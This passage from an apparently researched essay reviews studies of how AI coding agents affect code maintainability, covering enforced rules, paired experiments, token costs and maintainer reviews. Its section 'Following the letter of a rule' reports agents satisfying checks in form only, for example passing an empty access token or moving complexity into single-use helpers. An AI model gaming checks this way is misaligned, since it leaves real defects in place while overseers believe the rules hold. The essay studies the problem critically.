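| GPT 5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

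The anti-slop prompt, which lists what to avoid, made the code tidier than asking for a plan did. But with it, GPT 5.5 passed only 18 of the 196 checkpoints, compared with 29 with the standard prompt. The drop is smaller, from 28.1 to 24.0 percent, when only the tests for the newest specification count. The standard-prompt figures also come from each model's best run, which may make the other prompts look worse than they are. Some of the loss may still be real, because an agent that avoids unnecessary checks will sometimes leave out one that a hidden test requires.

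The averages in the table don't show whether the code got worse more slowly. Suppose that erosion starts at 0.40 with the standard prompt and rises by 0.03 at each checkpoint. A better prompt could lower the starting point or the rate of increase:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 8 | Checkpoint 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Better start, same decline | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
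| Same start, slower decline | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

These numbers are invented. Code that starts out better is ahead at checkpoint 8, where the longest SlopCodeBench problems end, but by checkpoint 20 code that declines more slowly is well ahead. The rate of decline therefore matters more than the starting point for a project like k10s, which went through 234 commits.

Orlanski and colleagues found that the prompts usually improved the initial code, but quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint across the prompts. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved between the first checkpoint and the last. A list of patterns to avoid may mainly affect how an agent writes each new piece of code, and do little to help it notice that the old design no longer fits.

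### One rule in three forms

A project can also turn a rule into something that stops the work when an agent breaks it. Take a rule that would have prevented the broken sorting in k10s. As prose in an instruction file, it might look like this:

```
Never flatten structured data into strings.
Define a type with named fields.
```

Here is the same rule as a type in Go:

```go
type NodeRow struct {
    Name   string
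    Status string
    Free   int
}

func sortByFree(rows []NodeRow) {
    sort.Slice(rows, func(i, j int) bool {
        return rows[i].Free < rows[j].Free
    })
}
```

If an agent passes lists of strings to `sortByFree`, the program won't compile.

The third form is a short script that runs whenever someone builds the program. It searches the folder that holds the views for `[][]string`, Go's notation for a list of lists of strings:

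```sh
if grep -rnF --include='*.go' '[][]string' views/; then
  echo "Table rows need a type with named fields."
  echo "See NodeRow for an example."
  exit 1
fi
```

If the search finds a match, the script prints its location and the message, and the build fails. The agent sees this output just as it sees a failing test, and can fix the code before it finishes.

| Form | What it can catch | What gets past it | What it costs |
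|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Any case the agent recognises, including ones nobody foresaw | Whatever the agent overlooks or misjudges | A little more input in every session |
| Type | Strings passed to code that expects a `NodeRow` | A new function written for lists of strings | Defining the type and converting old code |
| Build check | `[][]string` anywhere in the folder | Strings stored in some other form | Maintaining the script and its exceptions |

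The build check will need exceptions because the program eventually has to turn every table into text to show it on screen. A function that does only this may have a good reason to return a `[][]string`.

### Following the letter of a rule

An agent could satisfy all three forms with this code:

```go
type NodeRow struct {
    Fields []string
}

sort.Slice(rows, func(i, j int) bool {
    return rows[i].Fields[3] < rows[j].Fields[3]
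})
```

The code defines a type with a named field and never uses `[][]string`. But the sort still depends on position 3, so adding a column near the front breaks it as before.

Agents have used similar workarounds in practice. When the compiler rejected a missing access token in CCMenu, Doernenburg's agent supplied an empty string. When Chapados and colleagues had a program report complex functions, agents moved much of the complexity into helpers used only once. The agents may not have intended to evade the checks, since in each case the smallest edit that satisfied the check left the underlying problem in place.

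A rule about dependencies can fail in the same way. In the Visual Studio Code example, a check could collect every import, meaning each line by which one file uses another, and compare their layers:

```python
order = ["base", "platform", "editor", "workbench"]

for user, used in imports:
    if order.index(used) > order.index(user):
        fail(f"{user} must not depend on {used}")
```

This check would pass when the agent puts the path function in workbench, because workbench is allowed to use its own code. The check fails only later, when code in the editor layer imports the function. The agent can then move the function down to base, which is what the rule is for, or copy it into the editor layer, which also makes the check pass.

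One remedy is to also test for the harm directly. A test could create machines with 7 and 10 free processors, sort them, and check the order. It would fail if a new column shifted the positions, no matter how the program stores its rows. But the test protects only this table, while a rule about types also covers tables added later.

### What enforcement adds to advice

Sharma's ContextCov generates such checks from a project's instruction file. Some are linter rules, which search code for forbidden patterns. Others check imports against the permitted layers or intercept commands before they run. A few rules need judgement, such as Visual Studio Code's ban on using another component's stored data directly. An AI model reviews changes against those rules, but it can only issue warnings.

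Sharma tested this on 300 bug fixes in 12 Python projects, using GPT-5.2. The agent had the instruction file in every run. In some runs it also received feedback from either an AI reviewer or the generated checks, and could revise its work up to five times.

| What the agent had | Fixes that broke no rule | Bugs fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 5.5 minutes |
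| File and AI reviewer | 50.3% | 52.3% | 7.7 minutes |
| File and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 7.0 minutes |

With the checks, the agent broke fewer rules and fixed slightly more bugs. No violations of the architectural rules remained. The checks added about a minute and a half to each task.

The 88.3 percent figure is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the agent could revise its work until it passed the same checks that Sharma used for scoring. An agent that followed a rule's wording but missed its purpose would count as compliant. An AI model also compiled the instruction files from the projects' documentation and settings, so they probably contained more checkable rules than most real files do.

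The checks also raised false alarms. Sharma ran them on the projects' existing code and had people examine 384 of the reported violations, and about one in six was a false alarm. ContextCov also applies vague rules strictly. If the file has a rule to use pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, ContextCov blocks three rival tools everywhere, even if the author meant the rule for only one folder.

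The reviewer's result, which appears to show that AI review makes compliance worse, may be an error. The paper gives the same figures, 151 clean fixes and an average of 1.01 violations, for the reviewer's own verdicts on that code, so one set may be a copy of the other.

### Quality as a set of constraints

In *Agentic Code Quality*, Osmani (2026) argues that software quality now depends on the constraints that people set around their agents. Programmers used to judge quality by reading each other's code, but agents write too much for anyone to read it all. Perhaps nobody needs to read code when the stakes are low, as with a prototype or throwaway code. For other code, Osmani says, the constraints have to maintain quality in any change that a person doesn't read.

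He wants many different checks, including tests, limits on complexity, architecture rules and security scans, running both while the agent works and at the end. He cares more about how rigorous the checks are than how many there are. Mutation testing can test this by adding faults to the code and seeing whether the tests detect them. If agents produce changes faster than the checks can process them, a team can add checking capacity, slow the agents down or accept lower quality.

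Sharma's results support part of this, since enforced rules worked better than the same rules given as text. But a constraint only works if someone can state what they want precisely enough to check it. Osmani accepts this and wants people to focus on taste, intent and architecture. This only partly answers the original complaint, because a check can keep an agent within an architecture but can't detect when the project has outgrown it.

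### A million lines under fixed rules

The OpenAI team that gave up on its big AGENTS.md has taken this approach further than most. Over five months from August 2025, its agents wrote about a million lines of code for a product with hundreds of internal users. The team's engineers, three at first and later seven, wrote none of it. According to Lopopolo, they could review changes but did not have to, and other agents took over most of the review.

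The team gave the program a strict architecture from the start. Each business area has a fixed series of layers, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies may run in only one direction. Linters and tests enforce this, along with naming rules and limits on file size. The team had Codex write the linters with error messages that explain how to fix each violation, so an agent gets the relevant instruction when it breaks a rule. When written guidance isn't enough, the team turns it into an automatic check.

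One of its rules, similar to the k10s rule about strings, is that agents must convert outside data into a known form as soon as it enters the program, so that later code doesn't rely on guesses about what the data contains. The team doesn't prescribe how agents do this. Lopopolo says that the code doesn't always match human style preferences, and that the team accepts this as long as the code is correct, maintainable and clear to future agents.

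The checks did not keep the code tidy on their own. Agents copied poor patterns that were already in the repository. The team at first spent every Friday cleaning up, then gave much of that work to agents.

Lopopolo estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. He is describing his own company's product, and no second team built the same program without the rules, so his account can't show how much the rules contributed. He also says the team does not yet know how the architecture of a program written entirely by agents will hold up over years.

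## What the next agent pays

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI accepts code that people would have written differently, as long as future agents can work with it. Researchers can test this by giving an agent the same task twice, once on human-written code and once on agent-written code. SWE-Milestone came close to this test, but its scores could not show whether bugs or tangled code caused the harm. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to an answer.

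### One task on two versions of the code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called CodeThread, built from 1,377 tasks in four existing benchmarks. Each task is an issue from a project on GitHub, and hidden tests check whether a solution resolves it. For each task, the researchers emptied a few of the project's functions, keeping only their names and inputs, and had an agent write the missing code from a description. This gave them two versions of the project, one with the developers' original functions and one with the agent's.

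An agent then worked on the real issue in each version, using the same model both times, so a consistent difference in the resolve rate (the percentage of tasks after which the required tests pass) should come from who wrote the earlier functions. The researchers kept only cases in which the agent-written functions passed all the existing tests and did not already resolve the issue.

This table shows how many percentage points the resolve rate changed when agents worked on agent code instead of human code. It covers the 406 tasks on which the researchers could compare all four models:

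| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The rate fell in 12 of the 16 combinations, but some of these results are based on very few tasks. Every difference in the Multilingual row amounts to a single task. On FeatBench, Claude's gain amounts to one task and GPT-5's large loss to two. SWE-bench Pro provides the strongest evidence because it has the most tasks and its changes are longer and often span several files. GLM 4.7 resolved 45.2 percent of those tasks on human code and 32.0 percent on agent code.

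The average loss across all 406 tasks and all four models was about 5.5 points. It was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

Each agent tried each task only once, so chance alone would make some pairs of runs end differently. Across all the usable runs, 454 pairs ended differently, and in 64.3 percent of these the agent succeeded on the human code and failed on the agent code. If it made no difference who wrote the earlier code, that share should be about 50 percent.

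### Changes that the existing tests missed

Patel and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the cases that agents lost on agent code from the ones they won. They compared the agent's functions with the developers' on cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and two measures of length, and none of these differences predicted the outcome.

What did matter was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors. This is one kind of behavioural drift, in which the agent's version of a function behaves differently from the original although it passes the same tests. Here is an invented example. The developers' function converts an amount of money to dollars:

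```python
def convert(amount, currency, rates):
    return amount * rates[currency]
```

The agent's version adds a default exchange rate:

```python
def convert(amount, currency, rates):
    return amount * rates.get(currency, 1.0)
```

If the table of rates has no entry for the yen, the developers' version stops with a Python `KeyError`, while the agent's version treats one yen as one dollar. Both versions pass the existing tests, which only use currencies from the table. Both are two lines long and have a cyclomatic complexity of 1.

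Now someone asks for a function that adds up a list of orders and reports any in an unknown currency. The next agent writes this:

```python
def total_orders(orders, rates):
    total, skipped = 0, []
    for order in orders:
        try:
            total += convert(order.amount, order.currency, rates)
        except KeyError:
            skipped.append(order)
    return total, skipped
```

An order for 5,000 yen goes on the list of skipped orders if the function uses the developers' `convert`. The agent's `convert` never raises the error, so the function adds 5,000 dollars to the total and reports nothing. An agent that reads `convert` carefully might notice the default and check the currency itself.

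In this example, needless defensive code hides a failure that later code needs to detect. A reviewer who sees only one change can mistake such code for harmless clutter.

In one of the real cases, an agent working on a TypeScript program gave a menu option a "disabled" property that the developers' version did not have, and clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. The next agent left the property in place and also gave it to a new option. All nine tests of the new feature failed because the dialog never appeared.

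The odds that a case favoured the human code were 1.83 times as high when input checks or error handling had changed (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, if 60 percent of the cases with different outcomes favoured human code without such a change, about 73 percent would favour it with one. An AI model identified the changes, and a human check of 50 of its labels confirmed 48. A second AI model's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

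But drift explains only some of the loss. In 262 cases, the agent failed on the agent code but not on the human code, and the two differed in more than style. An AI model traced 54 of those failures, or 20.6 percent, to the difference. Most of the others remain unexplained. Agents were also more likely to fail on agent code when their second change to it was longer than their second change to the human code. That could mean the agent code was awkward to extend, or that a struggling agent writes more. An earlier version of the study, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, reported larger increases in complexity and verbosity when agents built on agent code.

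The study's design may favour human code. The researchers discarded cases in which the agent's first version already resolved the later issue, although agent code would have been the better starting point in those cases. The developers also wrote the hidden tests with their own code in mind, and the models may have seen that code in training.

The experiment also leaves out most of what people mean by architecture. People had already chosen each function's name, inputs and place in the program, and the agents filled in the code. An agent could still write a clumsy function, but it could not create a god object or divide the program into the wrong modules.

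### Three changes in a row

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate bugs from badly organised code. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode contains three actual changes by the project's developers, in their original order.

Pan and colleagues had coding agents make three successive changes, each in a fresh session that built on the previous agent's code. For comparison, the agents also attempted the second and third tasks starting from code in which the developers had made the earlier changes. The researchers ran five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and obtained 1,996 pairs of results for the later tasks.

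Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of these tasks when they built on their own history, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the gap was 1.8 points in the other direction, so the later losses are unlikely to be chance.

Those figures measure only whether agents solved the new task. Maintainers also want earlier features to keep working. When the tests for every earlier change also had to pass, agents succeeded 33.6 percent of the time when they started from the developers' history and 19.6 percent when they started from their own, a gap of 14.0 points.

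Pan and colleagues then divided the tasks according to whether the agent's own code already failed any earlier test before the new task began. Such a failure is an inherited test failure. The percentages show how often an agent solved the new task with all earlier tests passing:

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Tasks | From developers' history | From own history |
|---|---|---|---|
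| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| Passes them, and the new task isn't already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

About two thirds of the tasks started with an inherited test failure, and agents almost never repaired it. Part of the gap in the first row comes from the scoring, because a task with an old failure couldn't count as a success unless the agent fixed that failure. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often when they inherited a failure.

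The disadvantage disappeared where the agent's code passed all earlier tests. After the researchers removed tasks that earlier work had already solved or that they could not check, agents did 2.7 points better on their own history, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1.

### How one bug spreads

A case from a project called python_unidiff shows how an inherited failure can spoil the next task. The project reads diffs, which are listings of the differences between two versions of a file. An agent had to add a function that reads a diff from a string. The developers had wrapped the string so that the program could read it like a file, while the agent split it into lines. The two methods give slightly different results:

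```python
from io import StringIO

text = "first\nsecond\n"

list(StringIO(text))    # ['first\n', 'second\n']
text.splitlines()       # ['first', 'second']
```

The `\n` marks the end of a line. The agent's method removes these marks, and its function failed the hidden tests.

The next task was to accept strings in another part of the program. When the agent started from the developers' code, it used their method and passed, but when it started from its own code, it used the line-splitting method again and failed. Following an existing pattern is usually good practice, but here it repeated the same bug in a second place.

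The agent couldn't see the tests that its first function failed. In an ordinary project, tests for a finished feature usually stay in the repository, so the next agent could run them and find the problem. Inherited failures therefore probably do less harm in projects that keep good tests and run them after every change.

In 26 percent of the cases with inherited failures, tests failed because they used names or function inputs that the agent's code did not have. In another 28 percent, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. Even when the inherited failures were only wrong results, the agents solved the new task 4.4 percentage points less often.

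### What the passing cases can show

Pan and colleagues conclude that agent-written code that passes all earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' code. That is a strong claim for the evidence they have.

The 2.7-point gain is on the combined measure, which also requires the earlier tests to pass. On the new task alone, agents did 1.1 points worse when working from their own history, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. So the experiment found no measurable disadvantage, but it can't rule out one of almost 4 points.

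The tasks in the passing group, which all followed successful work by the agent, were also easier than the rest. Even when agents started from the developers' code, they succeeded more than twice as often on these tasks as on the others. Both runs in each pair attempt the same task, so the comparison is fair within this group, but it is weak evidence about the harder tasks where an agent is more likely to write tangled code.

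The projects and the changes to them were also small, which left little room for tangled code. The median project had 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' median change altered 17 lines in one file. The largest file in k10s was almost as long as a typical project in this experiment.

Within the passing group, the researchers compared each of the agents' changes with the developers' version on six properties, including its length, its complexity and how many other parts of the program it affected. None of these predicted when agents would fail on their own history but succeed on the developers'. Only 36 tasks had that outcome, however, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The clearest pattern was that agents did better, and used fewer tokens, when their earlier changes had touched functions that the next task also needed to change.

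One of the researchers' own examples shows that passing tests is not always enough. An agent had to make a project called parse_crontab work in Python 3, where a function that Python 2 called `xrange` has the name `range`. The developers had added a rule for the whole file:

```python
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    xrange = range
```

The agent replaced `xrange` with `range` only in the function that the task used, a narrower fix than the developers'. Its code passed the tests for that change and the next one. By the third task, the file contained other code that relied on `xrange`, and 8 of 10 tests failed because Python 3 doesn't recognise that name.

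### Why the two experiments disagree

CodeThread found a loss on agent code that had passed the existing tests, and SWE-Maintain did not. The results disagree less than they seem to, because the CodeThread tasks most like SWE-Maintain's are the small bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, where the average loss across the four models was 3.8 points. That is about the largest loss consistent with SWE-Maintain's results for the new task alone.

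The largest losses in CodeThread were on SWE-bench Pro, where the developers' fixes touched about five files and eleven functions on average. Differences in the inherited code may matter more when a task depends on more of it, but Patel and colleagues did not isolate the effect of task size, and GPT-5 showed no loss on these tasks.

The tests also differ. In SWE-Maintain, each earlier change has its own hidden tests, which researchers chose or wrote to detect that change, and code in the passing group has passed all of them. In CodeThread, the agent's functions only had to pass the tests that the project happened to have, so some of what CodeThread calls drift might have counted as an inherited test failure in SWE-Maintain. In the currency example, one more test with a missing exchange rate would catch the drift.

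The choice of models may also affect the results. CodeThread used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SWE-Maintain used newer ones. Neither experiment used the strongest models available in late 2026, which may write fewer bugs and recover from them more often.

Both experiments suggest that the next agent has trouble mainly when the code it inherits doesn't do what the rest of the project expects. Neither found that long or complex code predicts failure on the next task, so a low complexity score is weak evidence that the next agent will succeed. Structure may still matter, because these tasks gave agents little opportunity to write badly structured code.

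### Whether tidier code helps an agent

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) left authorship aside and varied only how tidy the code was. They compared a cleaner and a messier version of each of six programs, and both versions behaved the same. Agents made three tidy programs messier by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into larger ones, and they cleaned up three messier programs. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. Most of the tasks involved the code that differed most between versions.

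The agent passed 91.3 percent of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1 percent on the messier code, so cleaner code made no real difference to success. But scores this high left little room for improvement.

The agent did less work on the cleaner code. On average, it read 7.1 percent fewer tokens, wrote 8.5 percent fewer, and went back to files it had already edited 34 percent less often. But the results varied widely between tasks. Among the 27 tasks that involved parts of the code where the versions differed, the cleaner version needed fewer input tokens on 16 and more on 11. Across ten runs of the same task on the same code, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest.

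The benefit depended on the task. The agent read 10.7 percent fewer tokens on the cleaner code when a change involved several modules, but 1.8 percent more when the work was concentrated in one complicated function or class.

Two of the tasks suggest why. In commons-bcel, a library for working with Java programs, two functions each contained a switch statement of several hundred lines, with a branch for every kind of instruction. The clean-up replaced both functions with short ones that each called about ten named helpers. The agent could now search for the helper it needed, and used 35 percent fewer input tokens. In the other program, genie, the clean-up added helpers around some complicated logic but left that logic in place. The agent had more functions to read and used 8 percent more tokens.

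This fits what Chapados and colleagues found when agents lowered their erosion scores by moving code into helpers used only once. Splitting a function helps the next agent if the agent can go straight to the right piece, but only adds to the reading if the agent still has to read all the pieces.

Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness, and they chose the programs and tasks themselves. Their result is still not very flattering to the tool, since cleanliness made no difference to how often the agent succeeded.

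### Weaker models and tangled code

Weaker models seem to have more trouble with tangled code. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, used CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains features such as very complex functions or deep nesting. They asked models to refactor small Python programs from coding contests, then checked whether the programs still passed their tests. A score of 9 or more counted as healthy:

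| Model | Broken programs, healthy code | Broken programs, less healthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion parameters | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

All five medium-sized models in the study broke significantly more of the less healthy programs. For Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, although they attempted only 1,000 programs, not 5,000. Claude Code also broke few programs partly because its changes were so small. In more than half of the programs it refactored without breaking, the CodeHealth score stayed the same.

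The score only weakly predicted whether an individual program would fail. It did better than length, but the researchers had restricted the programs to between 60 and 120 lines, which limited how well length could predict failures. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth.

*From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) describes a later experiment in which an agent refactored 24,620 contest programs in three languages, with and without access to CodeHealth reports. The agent used the same Qwen model as in the table. It mostly made superficial edits without the reports, but tried more restructuring when it had them, using three to five times as many tokens.

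Overall, the reports helped. But on files that started below a score of about 4.9 for C++ or 7.1 for Python, the agent did worse with the reports than without them because its restructuring broke more programs. These were the files that most needed restructuring. The programs were single files of a few hundred lines at most, and the agent had no tests to run, so a stronger agent in a well-tested project might do much better.

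### Why long files use more tokens

Tangled code makes more work for a coding agent, partly because the agent has to read more. The model has no memory between steps, so the harness usually resends the earlier conversation at each step, including the files the agent has opened.

Suppose an agent reads a 2,000-line file with ten tokens per line and then takes 25 more steps. The file adds 20,000 tokens to the input of each step, or 500,000 in total. A 130-line file would add 32,500. Providers often charge less for repeated text, and agents can read just part of a file, so the difference in price is usually smaller than in this example.

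*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 465 sets of changes that agents had proposed to GitHub projects. Four AI agents reviewed each set, and a fifth made corrections based on their reviews. The researchers ran this process with three models and compared changes of similar size.

Each additional CodeHealth point was associated with 3.5 to 6.1 percent fewer tokens, depending on the model. At that rate, a typical healthy file, scoring 9.7, would take 22 to 35 percent fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one, scoring 2.8. The reviewers took more steps and read more text on the unhealthy code to make about the same number of comments.

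However, the unhealthy files were also much longer, with a median of 2,146 lines compared with 128 for healthy ones. When the researchers adjusted for file length, the association with CodeHealth disappeared for all three models. Length and CodeHealth were so closely related in this sample that their effects are hard to separate. Still, the result gives no reason to expect savings from a better score if the agent has to read the same long files.

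Complex functions and complex conditions weakly predicted how many tokens the corrections took, but duplication did not. Duplicated logic may add few tokens if the agent never opens the file containing the second copy. A token count from one review can't include the work needed later because the agent missed that copy.

File length can't be the whole explanation either. In commons-bcel, the clean-up left one of the two main files about the same size and made the other longer, yet the agent read far fewer tokens because it could find what it needed.

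### Large systems and hundreds of changes

k10s went through 234 commits, while CodeThread follows two changes, SWE-Maintain follows three, and Trivedi and Schmitt test one task at a time. SlopCodeBench has longer sequences than these studies, of up to eight steps, but it has no human-written versions of its programs for an agent to continue from.

Small effects could compound over a long series of changes. In SWE-Maintain, the gap on new tasks grew between the second and third changes, and even the best combination of system and model kept the code fully working through all three in only 24 percent of episodes. But two measurements can't establish a trend, and much of the harm came from bugs that a team with good tests would catch. Nobody knows whether a 7 percent saving in tokens would grow with the project, or whether an agent eventually can't add one feature without breaking another.

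The evidence from large projects is anecdotal. *CodeTaste* (2026) describes an attempt to build a web browser with autonomous agents. The project made notable early progress, then stalled because the agents could not keep extending their own code. It is unclear whether bugs or poor structure stopped them. The OpenAI team's agents did not stall, but they had strict architectural rules and regular clean-up.

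Researchers could test how much the structure matters by having agents make the same few hundred changes to two copies of a large program. They would maintain the architecture in one copy and let it decay in the other, while keeping both passing the same thorough tests. If the agents still began to fail more often on the decayed copy, or needed steadily more tokens for each change, inherited test failures could not be the reason.

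## What people and projects pay

Whoever runs an agent pays for the extra tokens and failed attempts when it struggles with code that another agent wrote. People also spend their own time extending such code, deciding whether to accept it, or trying to work out what it does.

### Extending code written with AI

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI help is harder for someone else to extend. The 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, worked on a Java web application called RecipeFinder. In the first stage, 76 of them added a feature, 39 with an AI assistant and 37 without. In the second stage, each of the other 75 received one of those solutions at random and extended it without AI.

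The second group took a median of 136 minutes on the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on the rest. Times varied so much that this difference could easily be chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. The quality of the extended code, measured with CodeHealth, did not differ significantly either. In the first stage, AI assistance had cut the median time by 30.7 percent, and there was no sign that this slowed the second group or made their code worse.

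The experiment can't rule out a slowdown of 38 minutes, which would be more than a fifth of the median time on code written without AI. Only a third of the 225 people assigned to the second stage submitted a valid solution. If people were more likely to give up on bad code, the completion times wouldn't reflect that.

A bigger limitation is that the first stage took place in late 2024, mostly with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and no participant handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. One developer with 30 years' experience described constantly reminding the AI to follow current practice and pointing out poor code until it produced something better. The result therefore applies to a single later change to code written under a professional's close supervision. We can infer little from it about a project like k10s, whose developer did not read the code for seven months.

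One participant pushed the AI as far as it would go and added 10,788 lines, while the longest solution written without AI added 660. The AI solution had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first stage because about 90 percent of it was comments, tests and a large library for styling web pages. CodeHealth averages over the program's files, so it doesn't fall just because there is far more code to maintain.

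### What maintainers turn down

Contributors to open-source projects usually propose changes through pull requests, which others can review. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge each one. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, asked four maintainers from three Python projects to make this decision about 296 changes by AI models. The changes were attempts to resolve real issues from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

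Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent with human work too, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling them which changes came from people. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR treats that figure as the best achievable score, so if maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50 percent.

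Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the models' test pass rate.

Maintainers could give poor code quality as the main reason for refusing a change, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's standards. But they refused some changes for functional faults that the tests had missed, either because the change did not solve the problem or because it broke other code.

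Attempts failed for different reasons depending on the model. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems, and it does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a person normally revises a change after a review. The human changes averaged only about 17 lines, and the newest model dates from September 2025. An earlier METR study looked at changes averaging over 500 lines, but it covered 18 tasks and METR's own staff did the reviewing, so the results are not comparable. More recent results from Senior SWE-bench, where models had low "tasteful"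 scores, suggest that the gap has not closed.

Each refusal makes work for the project, because someone has to read a change that passed its tests, find out what is wrong with it, and either explain the problem or fix it.

### Duplication that reviewers let through

Maintainers in METR's study were looking for reasons to accept or refuse code, but in everyday review, people may not notice that a new function repeats an old one, especially if the names and syntax differ. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of duplication in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project.

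They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists. They compared every new function with every existing one and gave each pull request the score of its closest match. For example, if a pull request adds two functions whose best matches score 0.2 and 0.9, the pull request scores 0.9.

Agents' pull requests averaged 0.29, compared with 0.15 for people's. Cyclomatic complexity and the number of lines added hardly differed, so a team that tracked only those two measures would have seen nothing unusual.

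This evidence comes from one project, and a function similar to an existing one is not always unnecessary. Because the score depends on the single closest match, a pull request that adds more functions has more chances to score high. But the result fits Ma and colleagues' controlled tests, where agents rewrote logic they had already read.

Huang and colleagues also had a model label the emotions in reviewers' comments on 3,858 pull requests across many Python projects. Most comments were neutral, and those on agents' work showed less anger and disgust than those on people's work. The researchers suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, but reviewers may instead see no point in getting angry with a machine. The model was trained on general English, so its labels for technical comments are less reliable, and nobody checked whether the reviewers had noticed the duplicates.

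Reviewers sometimes supply knowledge of the project that the agent lacked. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of humans'. When they did, they mostly gave guidance, such as enforcing the project's conventions or explaining facts about it.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

A single pull request can't show whether a project slows down. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tracks 806 open-source projects that began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and compares them with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of adopting it. Most of the 806 began using Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

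The comparison is between the change in projects that adopted Cursor and the change in similar projects that did not. Suppose a project adds 1,000 lines a month before adopting Cursor and 1,500 afterwards, while similar projects without Cursor go from 1,000 to 1,200. The estimated effect of Cursor is the difference between 1,500 and 1,200, an increase of 25 percent. This method removes trends that affect all projects, such as a busy season or improvements in other AI tools.

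In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they would have without Cursor, and made 55 percent more commits. In the second month, the gain in commits was down to 14.5 percent, and after that there was no significant gain in speed. The other changes lasted:

| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30.3% |
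| Total cognitive complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%, could be chance |

Warnings and complexity are totals for the whole project, so they rise as a project grows. The researchers fitted a second model that accounts for the project's size and development speed. In that model, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9 percent higher. So most of the increase in warnings and complexity came from producing more code, and a smaller part from code that was more complex for its size.

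In the same model, complexity appears to slow later work, which is the mechanism behind Cunningham's debt metaphor. By the estimates in the paper's table, doubling a project's complexity would reduce the lines added in the next month by about 39 percent. The paper's text gives 64.5 percent, which does not match the table. Complexity would have to roughly quadruple to cancel Cursor's initial boost, but it rose by only 42 percent, so debt alone can't explain why the boost vanished so quickly.

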